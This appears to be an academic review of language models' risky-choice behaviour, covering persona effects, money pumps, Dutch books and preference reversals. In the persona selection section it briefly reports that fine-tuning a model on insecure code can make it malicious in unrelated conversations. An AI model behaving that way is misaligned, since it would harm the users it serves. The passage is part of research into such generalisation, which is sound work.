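The utility of a payoff x in this model is x^(1−r)/(1−r). A lottery that pays 20 or 0.5 with equal chances has an expected value of 10.25. Someone with the Sydney respondents' average r would accept about 7.3 for certain instead, while GPT-4o's simulated respondents would accept about 1.7. GPT-4o was too cautious in every city, and o1-mini in every city except Hong Kong.

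GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but it may not have captured real differences between their residents. The surveys in Dhaka and Nanjing used different lotteries, which could have produced the order on their own. The Sydney and Hong Kong surveys used the same nine lotteries, with the payoffs multiplied by 100 in Hong Kong. People were more cautious in Hong Kong than in Sydney. GPT-4o's choices differed in the same direction, and o1-mini's in the opposite direction.

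The excess caution fits the employee view, because a default attitude should appear when the prompt does not specify one. But the models may have misjudged how people in these cities choose. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to run the same lotteries with no character. The researchers also prompted the models to weigh expected income against potential risks, which may have encouraged caution.

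### Replaying a story without the persona

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared decisions with and without the persona. They stopped 40 stories partway through, half of them English magazine fiction and half Chinese drama scripts, and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they removed the character's traits, relationships and goals from the prompt, kept the name, location and factual memories, and asked the same model to act again.

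A separate model labelled the strength of each action as yield, hold, press, oppose or cross a line (for example, by theft or threats). It also judged which label the character's description called for, without seeing what the character had done, and sometimes accepted a neighbouring label too. The main analysis covers 2,824 decisions by characters whose interview answers stayed consistent with their descriptions.

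In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model's action without the persona already suited the character. Adding the persona made the model switch to an action that suited the character, whether or not its original action did, in 16–18% of decisions for five of the models and 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The action without the persona was too weak for the character in about one decision in six and too strong in one in ten.

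Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The results for each type of action complicate this conclusion. The last two columns compare the action taken with the persona to the one the character called for:

| Action called for | Share of decisions | Same action with persona | Same action without | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | 0% | 33% |
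| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 0% |

Characters who should have crossed a line did something weaker 20% of the time, and characters who should have yielded did something stronger 33% of the time. With the persona, actions were too strong in about 10% of decisions and too weak in about 7%. This looks more like a pull towards moderate actions than general caution. Some of that pull is inevitable, because crossing a line is the strongest action on the scale and yielding is the weakest, so any error in those cases is towards the middle.

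The three-quarters figure probably overstates how often the model would have acted that way by itself. The researchers removed the description but left the story so far, in which the character had often acted on it for many scenes. A model could infer from those scenes what the character would do next. This may be why the models still crossed a line in 66% of the cases that called for it, which one would not expect from an assistant with no assigned role.

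The model played some characters consistently in interviews but did not act as boldly as they would. One character was described as putting her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and the model affirmed this in every interview as her. But when a decision called for force, it backed down, just as it did without the description. Across characters, how accurately the model portrayed a character in interviews hardly predicted how much the persona changed its decisions.

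These results concern how hard a character pressures other people, not whether it accepts a gamble with known odds. Holding back can be the riskier choice, as in one story about a town that has pumped its lake dry.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. Their position is between pure role-play and a model with an attitude of its own. On this view, the default attitude belongs to a character, as in role-play theory, but this character is the one users normally meet.

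They describe post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. In simplified form,

P(character | training examples) ∝ P(character) × P(training examples | character)

Suppose a pretrained network gives equal probability to two versions of the Assistant. One is a careful adviser who refuses the coin toss to win $6 or lose $5 in 80% of runs, and the other is a gambler who refuses it in 20%. Overall, the network refuses half the time. Post-training then trains it on a set of conversations that the adviser is nine times as likely as the gambler to produce. The odds become 9:1 for the adviser, and the refusal rate rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, even if none of the conversations mentioned gambling.

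*The Persona Selection Model* argues that training leaves a range of possible Assistants and that the prompt can make some of them more likely, so the Assistant can vary with context. The paper leaves open whether the network has goals of its own or merely runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program.

Wang, Li and Chen's lottery results modestly support the idea that post-training replaces a mixture of characters with one. The best-fitting utility formula predicted about 70% of the pretrained Llama's choices and 94% of the instruction-tuned version's. But this gap could also arise if the pretrained model often failed to follow the task.

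The narrow effect of the fine-tuning is less favourable to the idea that training on bold lottery choices made the Assistant a bolder character. Such a character should also have become noticeably bolder about health and recreation. A defender of the idea could reply that people who take risks with money don't always take them elsewhere.

This flexibility is a weakness of the theory. In a discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which the theory attributes to malicious characters writing such code. The critic pointed out that well-meaning novices write most insecure code, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training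 examples contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which suggests malice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the theory more directly. After training on stories with opposing pairs of characters, models behaved like the character who more closely resembled an AI assistant.

For a bias in risky choice, the theory makes different predictions depending on which characters show it:

- **Only the default assistant.** Post-training probably favoured an assistant with this trait. The bias should be weak in the pretrained model and disappear when the prompt assigns a different character. Training that changes the assistant's personality could change the bias too, even if the training has nothing to do with gambling.
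- **Only other characters.** The model learned from pretraining how such people choose, but post-training favoured an assistant who chooses differently. The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, which appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, fits this case. The pretrained version should show the same bias when it continues a story about an ordinary person.
- **Every character.** If most people in the training text share the bias, the pretrained model should show it as well. If the bias spread from the Assistant to other characters, it should appear only after post-training. A preference for the first option might not belong to any character, and should remain even when the prompt says that a computer program is choosing.

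Preferences can spread beyond the Assistant's own answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, though a network with preferences of its own would produce the same result.

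Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside Google's Gemma 3 27B for preferences shared between characters. They used the default assistant's choices between tasks to find a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted which task the assistant would choose. The same direction partly predicted an evil character's choices (a correlation of 0.24), even though that character's preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). Adding or subtracting the direction also changed the choices of all six assigned characters tested.

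Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences behind all the characters. The characters seem to share some of the mechanisms that produce preferences but differ in what they prefer. If the same is true of gambles, a cautious character and a bold one could use the same internal signal but have different attitudes to risk.

### Separating a persona from an instruction

A model that gambles more after reading "you are a bold investor" may be playing a bold person, or it may be treating the sentence as an order to pick the riskier option. Such obedience can rely on surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. Kocielnik and colleagues derived internal directions from commands such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After they removed the components linked to surface cues, the directions had only 32% of their original effect on gambling choices. They acknowledge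 that some of those cues may be a legitimate part of the command.

Persona prompts can also change choices that they do not mention. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user preferred either variable or stable sales figures, then asked which phone case the user would choose. The stated risk preference affected whether the models chose bright orange or muted grey. Simple obedience would not explain this, because the prompt did not ask for a particular colour.

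Unrelated traits still affected the choice when the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference. Across five open models and 477 test scenarios about colours and sounds, changing such a trait shifted the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38–76% of scenarios. Stating a definite preference reduced this share to less than 4%. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colours to the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of the risk persona by 25.5 points.

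The model may be inferring a whole personality, or it may just associate "variable" with "vivid". Ren and colleagues tested for word association by using reds and blues of equal intensity. Two models hardly changed their choices, while two others still changed them on more than four-fifths of the items. Word association therefore explains the effect better in some models than in others.

An experiment could separate playing a character from obeying an instruction as follows:

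1. Give at least a dozen models the same gambles, with the order and labels of the options swapped in half of the runs. Include some in which the riskier option is worse whatever happens, such as an even chance of $1 or $9 against a certain $10.
2. Repeat the gambles with an order to choose the riskier option, a request to choose for a client who likes risk, and a biography that suggests boldness without mentioning risk or money.
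3. Run two controls, one with no added text and one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, include a control sentence of this kind in their study of risk personas.
4. Add choices that none of the prompts mentions, such as the disease problem in both of its wordings.

A model that simply obeys should, when ordered to choose the riskier option, take a gamble that pays $1 or $9 over a sure $10. The biography contains no order, so it should have little effect on this model. A model playing a bold person should accept more of the reasonable gambles after reading the biography but still refuse the $1-or-$9 gamble, since even someone who loves risk would rather have the $10. Its answers to the disease problem might also change, because a character has attitudes the prompt doesn't mention.

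The employee view predicts that the most cautious models will remain the most cautious when all of them receive the same bold biography. If the role instead replaces the default entirely, the original ranking should not predict the new one, unless the models also differ in how boldly they portray the same person.

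## Which biases can be turned into a sure loss

Someone who picks a 50-50 gamble between $1 and $9 over a certain $10 ends up with less money whatever the outcome. Most biases in risky choice lose money less obviously, because each choice looks reasonable by itself. A trader can exploit some of them with a money pump, a series of trades that together guarantee the biased person a loss. Other biases can ruin a gambler without making a loss certain.

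### How a money pump works

Suppose someone can hold £4 in cash, a safer bet with a 60% chance of £8, or a bolder bet with a 30% chance of £18. This person prefers the bolder bet to the cash, the safer bet to the bolder bet, and the cash to the safer bet. A trader who charges 10p per swap can then lead the person in a circle:

1. The person pays 10p to exchange the £4 for the bolder bet.
2. The person pays 10p to exchange the bolder bet for the safer one.
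3. The person pays 10p to exchange the safer bet for £4.

The person has the same £4 as before but is 30p poorer, without having played either bet. The trader can repeat the cycle of trades for as long as the preferences last. The pump fails if any of the three preferences is too weak for the person to pay 10p to act on it, or if the person changes their mind partway through.

Some people have preferences like these. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews four experiments in which Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave people three choices of this kind. Of 1,856 sets of choices, 13.9% formed the circle above and 2.9% formed the opposite one. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce each circle 12.5% of the time, so the imbalance between the two circles is better evidence of circular preferences than their total.

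*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a cycle of preferences that a trader can exploit without charging a fee. Suppose a model prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A. If it also prefers A to B and B to A+, a trader can swap its A+ for B and then its B for A, leaving it with an option it likes less than the one it started with. The paper concludes that language models are not yet fully coherent. However, the models were forced to choose, and a model with no preference between B and either version of A could pick B over A+ and A over B without having circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that models' preferences between portfolios were almost perfectly transitive, so a trader could rarely exploit those preferences in this way.

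### Biases that lose money without a pump

Loss aversion alone does not create circular preferences. A chooser with λ = 2 assigns each gamble a value and takes the one with the higher value, and a ranking by numbers can't be circular. If this chooser refuses a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, they give up fifty cents on average but don't incur a sure loss.

This holds only if the chooser considers its bets together. Suppose it holds two bets on the same coin toss. One wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails, and the other wins $6 on tails and loses $5 on heads. Together they pay $1 whichever side comes up. Judged separately, each bet is worth −2, as bad as losing $1 for certain, so the chooser would pay 90 cents to get rid of each, or $1.80 in total to give up a certain $1. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students made a similar mistake with their two side-by-side decisions. A language model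 that receives each bet in a new conversation cannot combine them.

Preferring bets that lose money on average can also be consistent. Imagine a player at Lee and colleagues' slot machine who values a balance at the square of its dollar amount. Keeping $100 is worth 100² = 10,000, while staking it all on a 30% chance of $300 is worth 0.3 × 300² = 27,000. This player prefers the bet even though it returns only $90 on average. A money pump guarantees a loss even if every bet wins, but this player might profit from any single game, despite almost certainly going bankrupt by playing for long enough. Loss chasing doesn't guarantee a loss either, because a larger stake after a loss may win the money back.

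The certainty effect also seems harmless in a single choice, but it can be exploited when a gamble has two stages. Someone with this bias prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Suppose this person holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if a draw succeeds, which happens 25% of the time. They pay $1 to exchange it for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the same draw succeeds, or 20% overall. If the draw succeeds, they pay another $1 to switch back to the certain $3,000. Compared with keeping the original ticket, they lose $1 if the draw fails and $2 if it succeeds. This sure loss depends on the person judging each trade only by what can still happen.

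### When the description or the history changes the choice

Framing breaks the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. In the disease problem, the certain programme was 50 percentage points more popular when the text described lives saved instead of deaths. If the same people had answered both versions, at least half would have had to change their choice. A trader could describe the outcomes to such a person as deaths and charge a fee to exchange the certain programme for the gamble, then describe them as lives saved and charge another fee to change back.

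This requires a chooser who does not notice that the options are the same. Studies of language models usually give the model no chance to notice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), for instance, sent 2,880 prompts to each of seven models and never showed a model two descriptions of the same problem in one query. A model that gives conflicting advice under these conditions might refuse the second trade if it could see the first.

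In the same way, a trader could exploit a habit of choosing whichever option comes first by always listing the new item first. This would work only if the model kept the habit when each exchange costs money. For most models, even a small fee might be enough to stop this, because the habit mainly shows up when the options are close in value.

Sunk-cost choices are harder to classify. Someone who would refuse to start a project but insists on finishing it after spending $10 million is not necessarily contradicting themselves. Braga points out that people may care about how an outcome comes about, and if they do, that should count as part of the outcome. "Finish what I started" and "fund something new" are then different options, which a person can consistently treat differently.

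If finishing a project costs another $3 million and will bring in exactly $2 million, continuing means a sure financial loss of $1 million. A person who hates waste may think avoiding it is worth that much. But any choice would be consistent if every detail of history could count, so this defence needs independent evidence that the chooser cares about waste. Experiments that changed only past spending found almost no sunk-cost effect in language models, so there is little sign that they do.

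### A pump built from prices

Preference reversals provide a more direct way to build a pump. Suppose a chooser prices a safer bet at $4 and a riskier one at $6 but, when offered both, takes the safer one. A trader can proceed as follows:

| Trade | Bet held afterwards | Money gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Safer | $0 |
| Chooser sells the safer bet for $4 | None | +$4 |
| Chooser buys the riskier bet for $6 | Riskier | −$2 |
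| Chooser swaps the riskier bet for the safer one | Safer | −$2 |

The chooser again holds the safer bet but is $2 poorer. The pump relies on the chooser being willing to buy a bet at the same price they would sell it for. But experimenters often ask for the lowest price at which someone would sell a bet, and people usually demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. If the chooser would sell the riskier bet for no less than $6 but would pay only $3.50 for it, the second trade would not happen.

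In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein stated this premise openly to a student who had valued a riskier bet at 550 points and a safer one at 400, but always chose the safer one. She suggested that someone who values a bet at 550 points ought to be willing to pay 550 points for it, and the student agreed. The student bought the riskier bet for 550 points, exchanged it for the safer one, and sold that back for 401, losing 149 points to Lichtenstein even though 401 was more than the safer bet could ever pay. The student admitted that the answers were inconsistent, but would not give up the preference for the safer bet and was reluctant to lower the price of the riskier one.

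Whether people name selling or buying prices affects how often reversals occur. Braga gives the rates from two of the original experiments with imaginary payoffs. When people named selling prices, they chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and the opposite reversal occurred in 3.1%. When they named buying prices, the rates were 27.1% and 12.7%.

Someone who states a high buying price for a bet may still not buy it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of money that fell between the two prices they had given. In 84% of these reversals, people preferred the money to the riskier bet, although they had priced the bet higher. Such people would refuse to buy the bet for that sum if the trader offered them a choice between the bet and the money. Only 10% of the reversals involved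 a full circle of choices like the one in the £4 example. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, mostly because people overpriced the riskier bet.

### Preference reversals in four models

In a preregistered experiment in 2026, a researcher made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a riskier one of roughly similar expected value, and eight further pairs in which one bet was clearly better. For each pair, the researcher asked each model in separate sessions which bet it preferred, how much it would sell the safer bet for, and how much it would sell the riskier bet for. Each question had three wordings, and each wording was run ten times at the lowest reasoning setting and ten times at the highest.

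Because no session contained both a choice and a price, the researcher calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. If x is the share of answers that choose the safer bet and y is the probability that its price is higher, with ties split equally, the inconsistency rate is

x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and the two responses are independent, its choices and prices will favor different bets 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of the time.

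With the main wording, the average rate fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest. It fell for all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. The rate was low on pairs where one bet was clearly better, so the models could tell good bets from bad ones when probability and payoff did not conflict.

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 48.4% figure is weaker evidence of a conflict between choices and prices than two other results. The first is a comparison of reversals in the two directions, which *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes as the usual method in experiments on people. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest settings, these rates were 25.4% and 5.3%. The second is the least disagreement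 that any pairing of the answers could produce, which the researcher calculated as the gap between x and y. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so most of the inconsistency that remained after long reasoning did not come from pairing the answers at random.

However, random mistakes can also produce a lopsided pattern, even when the chooser has a stable preference. A chooser who prefers the safer bet but makes mistakes in 10% of choices and 40% of pricings would show the common reversal in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases and the opposite one in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, much like the models.

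Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, test this explanation for people. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers favouring the safer and the riskier bet, and b and c the shares of the two reversals. If everyone has a stable preference and makes independent mistakes, the share q of people who prefer the safer bet must satisfy

q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

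The left side can never exceed 0.25. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where 45.6% of answers were reversals, the right side is 0.29, so random mistakes alone do not fit the data. Random mistakes did fit the data when experimenters played the bets, even if nobody received any money. Nobody played the models' bets, so it would be useful to test whether playing them and showing a model the results has the same effect.

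The experiment on the four models was far from an actual money pump. The models named prices with no record of their choices, and a model that saw all three trades together might refuse the last one. A trader could keep the sessions separate, but then it is less clear that the same chooser made all three trades. The experiment asked only for selling prices, so it did not establish what the models would pay for the riskier bet. The inconsistency rate also counts a fifty-cent price difference the same as a five-dollar one, although only the size of the difference determines what a trader could gain.

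A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated preferences predicted the advice they gave but had no significant effect on tasks in which they acted as agents. A convincing test of whether a bias can be turned into a sure loss would give a model an account balance and real offers to buy, sell and swap, then check whether the balance falls.

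### People who lost money to a pump

Experimenters have carried out such trades with people. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), participants priced the bets in six pairs and chose one bet from each pair, then did both again. For one group, the experimenter pumped every reversal once after each run. Someone who chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the riskier bet at $5 had to buy the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one and sell that for $3. These participants knew that they might have to trade on their answers, but nobody had told them about the pump. Some participants received pricing instructions designed to avoid the conflict between buying and selling prices, and their results were much the same.

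| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average price gap, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group and by a ninth in the other. But the pumped group started with more reversals and ended with almost as many as the other group, so part of its larger fall may have been chance. The price gaps are somewhat stronger evidence. Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives a rough estimate of how much a trader could take from each person. That estimate fell by 64% in the pumped group and by 37% in the other.

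In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), people priced two gambles and chose between them. If a person's prices and choice disagreed, the experimenter used a money pump to take real money from that person, then repeated the same pair until the prices and choice agreed. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to become consistent. Only five of these 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third.

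Someone who loses money every time two answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, so becoming more consistent does not show that people discovered what they really preferred. But the greater consistency carried over to other tasks. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes later experiments in which people who had been through a pump also became more consistent about imaginary bets, mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier ones. Explaining the pump with imaginary examples was enough to produce these effects.

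Loomes and colleagues doubt that such lessons are common in everyday life, where people encounter transparent money pumps mostly in confidence tricks. In their experiment, preference reversals did not decline as people traded repeatedly in a market without a money pump.

A language model that starts each session without a record of earlier trades can't learn from its losses as Chu and Chu's participants did. It may not need that experience if a written explanation in the prompt works as well for models as it did for people. However, the four models gave conflicting prices and choices even though their training text probably contains many explanations of money pumps. A fair comparison would therefore run the same trades with and without a record of the model's losses.

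### Dutch books against stated probabilities

Unlike a money pump, which relies on inconsistent preferences, a Dutch book relies on inconsistent probabilities. It is a set of bets, each fair by someone's stated probabilities, that together lose that person money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A trader can charge the forecaster 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays $1.10 in total and gets back $1 either way.

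Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how much a trader could make from a model's forecasts in this way. They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. Each question went to a separate session. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

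| Range of the next return | Probability |
|---|---|
| From −1 to just below 0 | 0.4000 |
| From 0 to just below 1 | 0.3833 |
| From −1 to just below 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two ranges together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A ticket on a range pays $1 if the return falls in that range. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.7833/3 = $0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.8167/3 = $0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the trader collects a third of a dollar on one of the narrow tickets and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader makes about 1.1 cents.

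Andrews and Sarkar call the best possible result of this kind the arbitrage profit. For stated probabilities pᵢ and stakes bᵢ, it is

max over b of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake means selling a ticket. The limit on total stakes prevents a trader from increasing the profit just by betting more. The result also equals the smallest amount d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the probabilities coherent. In the example, raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the sum correct.

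All 15 models gave some incoherent forecasts, but the degree of incoherence varied by a factor of about 100. The average profit from exploiting it was 0.2 cents per dollar staked for gpt-oss-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less. But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, such as a forecast that every stock is certain to rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

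In further tests, gpt-oss-120B's answers depended on how the researchers asked. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst remarks increased the profit about tenfold. Sampling noise was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in one query, the profit almost disappeared. The model could make its probabilities consistent when it saw all the questions together, which suggests that models might also resolve some preference reversals if they saw their prices and choices side by side.

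A model with incoherent probabilities could still have a consistent attitude to risk. Preference reversals can also occur without any disagreement about how likely the bets are to win, because the prompts in the experiment with the four models stated the odds.

Loss aversion also affects whether a trader could carry out a Dutch book. Suppose a model weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and gives an event a 40% chance, and a trader offers it 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The model would have a 60% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 40% chance of losing 60 cents, which it values at 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 2 × 0.60 = −0.24. It would refuse this bet and every other bet that is only fair by its own probabilities, so loss aversion would protect it. A risk-neutral model would be indifferent to each bet and would accept them all at slightly better prices.

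## Which kind of preference money-pump arguments require

If a trader took money from a language model through a series of swaps, that would show that the model can be exploited. Whether the model was irrational, and whether it would stop making the losing swaps, would depend on what kind of preferences, if any, lay behind its choices. A faulty vending machine that gives $1.10 in coins for every $1 note can also be exploited, but nobody would call it irrational or expect it to start giving the right change once it had lost enough money.

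### Three conclusions and their premises

To exploit a system, a trader needs only a predictable pattern of responses and one account that bears all the losses. The pattern can come from a mechanical fault, a habit or a preference. Without a single account, there may be no sure loss. For example, if three users each have a model make one swap for them, each pays 10p and may get something better in return, and none of them ends up with their original item and less money.

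For a money pump to show that a chooser is irrational, the chooser must know in advance which trades are coming, because losing money to someone who knows more isn't necessarily irrational (Gustafsson, 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). The preferences must also belong to the same chooser throughout. If a man buys a bicycle from a dealer for £50 and his sister sells it back for £40, the family is £10 poorer, but neither sibling has been inconsistent.

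To predict that the chooser will abandon the pattern, we need a reason for it to change. The chooser might notice the loss and be able to choose differently, or an outside process such as training might change the pattern. Noticing is not always enough. Most of Chu and Chu's participants became consistent after losing real money, but the student Lichtenstein interviewed admitted the inconsistency and kept the preference that caused it. Training can correct only losses that affect the training signal. If a trader turns up in one conversation in a million and takes 30p, the average loss is 0.00003p per conversation, which would hardly affect that signal.

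Someone with circular preferences can also avoid money pumps by never trading, but the preferences are still circular. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) describes this as a longstanding objection to the argument, since people can escape exploitation without removing the irrationality that was supposed to explain it.

### Three consistent characters in one network

Suppose a network can play three characters, each of which ranks three options consistently. Option A is £4 in cash, B is a safer bet and C is a riskier bet. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 10p per swap. Each character will pay 10p to swap to an option it prefers.

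| Character's ranking | Swaps A for C? | Swaps C for B? | Swaps B for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, A | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |

If the network plays a randomly chosen character at each offer, it accepts each swap two times in three. A trader who repeats refused offers then needs 1.5 offers per swap on average, so a full loop takes an average of 4.5 offers and costs the account 30p. If the network plays one character throughout, the trader can't complete the loop, because each character always refuses one of the swaps. The trader can collect at most two fees, in return for moving the character from its least preferred option to its favourite.

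No other mixture of consistent characters would complete the loop faster. A consistent character accepts at most two of the three swaps, so the three acceptance rates, p₁, p₂ and p₃, add up to at most 2. The average number of offers in a loop is 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃, which is smallest, at 4.5, when all three rates are 2/3. A model that accepted each swap 90% of the time would complete a loop in about 3.3 offers on average, which a random mixture of consistent characters could not explain.

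The test works only if the offers do not influence which character the model plays. A trader who describes the bolder bet like a casino would, and the cash like a pension leaflet would, might each time bring out a character who would accept the offer. The trader could then complete the loop in just three offers, even though every character's preferences were consistent.

Gustafsson uses the same three rankings for a different purpose. He imagines that a third of the population holds each ranking and that a dedicated democrat prefers whatever the majority prefers. The democrat's preferences are circular, even though each voter's are consistent. But the democrat has adopted the majority's preferences and would accept every swap, whereas nobody in the network has to hold those preferences.

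The example is hypothetical. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested had almost perfectly transitive preferences between portfolios once the order of the options was averaged out. A mixture like the one in the example would not produce such preferences.

### Who the chooser is

At least four things in this example could be the chooser. The network is the set of trained weights that computes the probabilities. A character is whoever the network plays at a given offer. The conversation is the text containing the offers and replies. The deployed system combines the network with its instructions, its software and the account.

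| Candidate | Present for every offer? | Preferences | Bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes | Circular on average, if it has any | No |
| Character | No | Consistent | Only for its own swap |
| Conversation | Only if it contains every offer | A mixture of the characters' | Only if the account belongs to it |
| Deployed system | Yes | Circular on average, if it has any | Yes |

The trader clearly exploits the deployed system, but it is harder to say what, if anything, is irrational, because the characters are consistent and it is unclear whether the network or the deployed system has preferences at all.

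Keeping one character throughout each conversation would not necessarily protect the account. Suppose each conversation starts with whatever option the last one ended with, and its character accepts swaps until it holds its favourite. This takes zero, one or two swaps, depending on the character, so the average cost is 10p per conversation. Each character is consistent and no single conversation contains a full loop, but over many conversations the account loses money as steadily as before.

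The philosopher Brian Hedden compared someone caught in a money pump to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses sensibly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the players are not irrational, perhaps a person's earlier and later selves are not irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, while the person in his examples has the same preferences at every moment. His reply seems right about that person, but it does not apply to a network that plays different characters from one offer to the next. Those characters do want different things, so Hedden's comparison fits the network rather well.

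### What a preference is

Whether the deployed system has circular preferences depends partly on what preferences are. In *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists observe. Behaviourists instead treat preferences as a way of redescribing what people do. Dietrich and List also reject the view that economists should explain choices by brain processes. They take a preference to be a state that motivates an agent's actions, so lacking a brain would not by itself prevent a language model from having preferences.

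The same choice can come from different preferences, which is a problem for behaviourism. Guala's *Preferences* (2019) gives the example of Tony, who prefers one pizzeria but goes to another because he thinks the first is closed. Vincent also goes to the second one, but because he likes it best. An observer who knows only where they ate cannot tell their preferences apart. Similarly, a model that refuses a gamble may dislike risk or may have miscalculated the odds.

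*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of this criticism but keeps the behavioural view of preference. Thoma argues that economists need some facts about people's minds to identify the options those people are choosing between, and can then read their preferences from their choices. Her *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* notes that most philosophers of decision theory hold the mentalist view.

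Her concession matters for framing effects. If a model represents "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as different outcomes, it can choose differently under the two descriptions without reversing a preference. To call the model inconsistent, one has to show that it treats them as the same outcome or argue that it should.

Guala rejects both positions and argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different physical causes. A person and a committee can both have circular preferences, though through very different processes. On this view, the deployed system might have circular preferences even if no character does. But the system differs from a voting committee because one randomly chosen character decides on each offer. If the three characters voted instead, the majority would accept every swap and the loop would take exactly three offers.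 Random selection gives the system a weaker disposition, which is perhaps not a preference at all.

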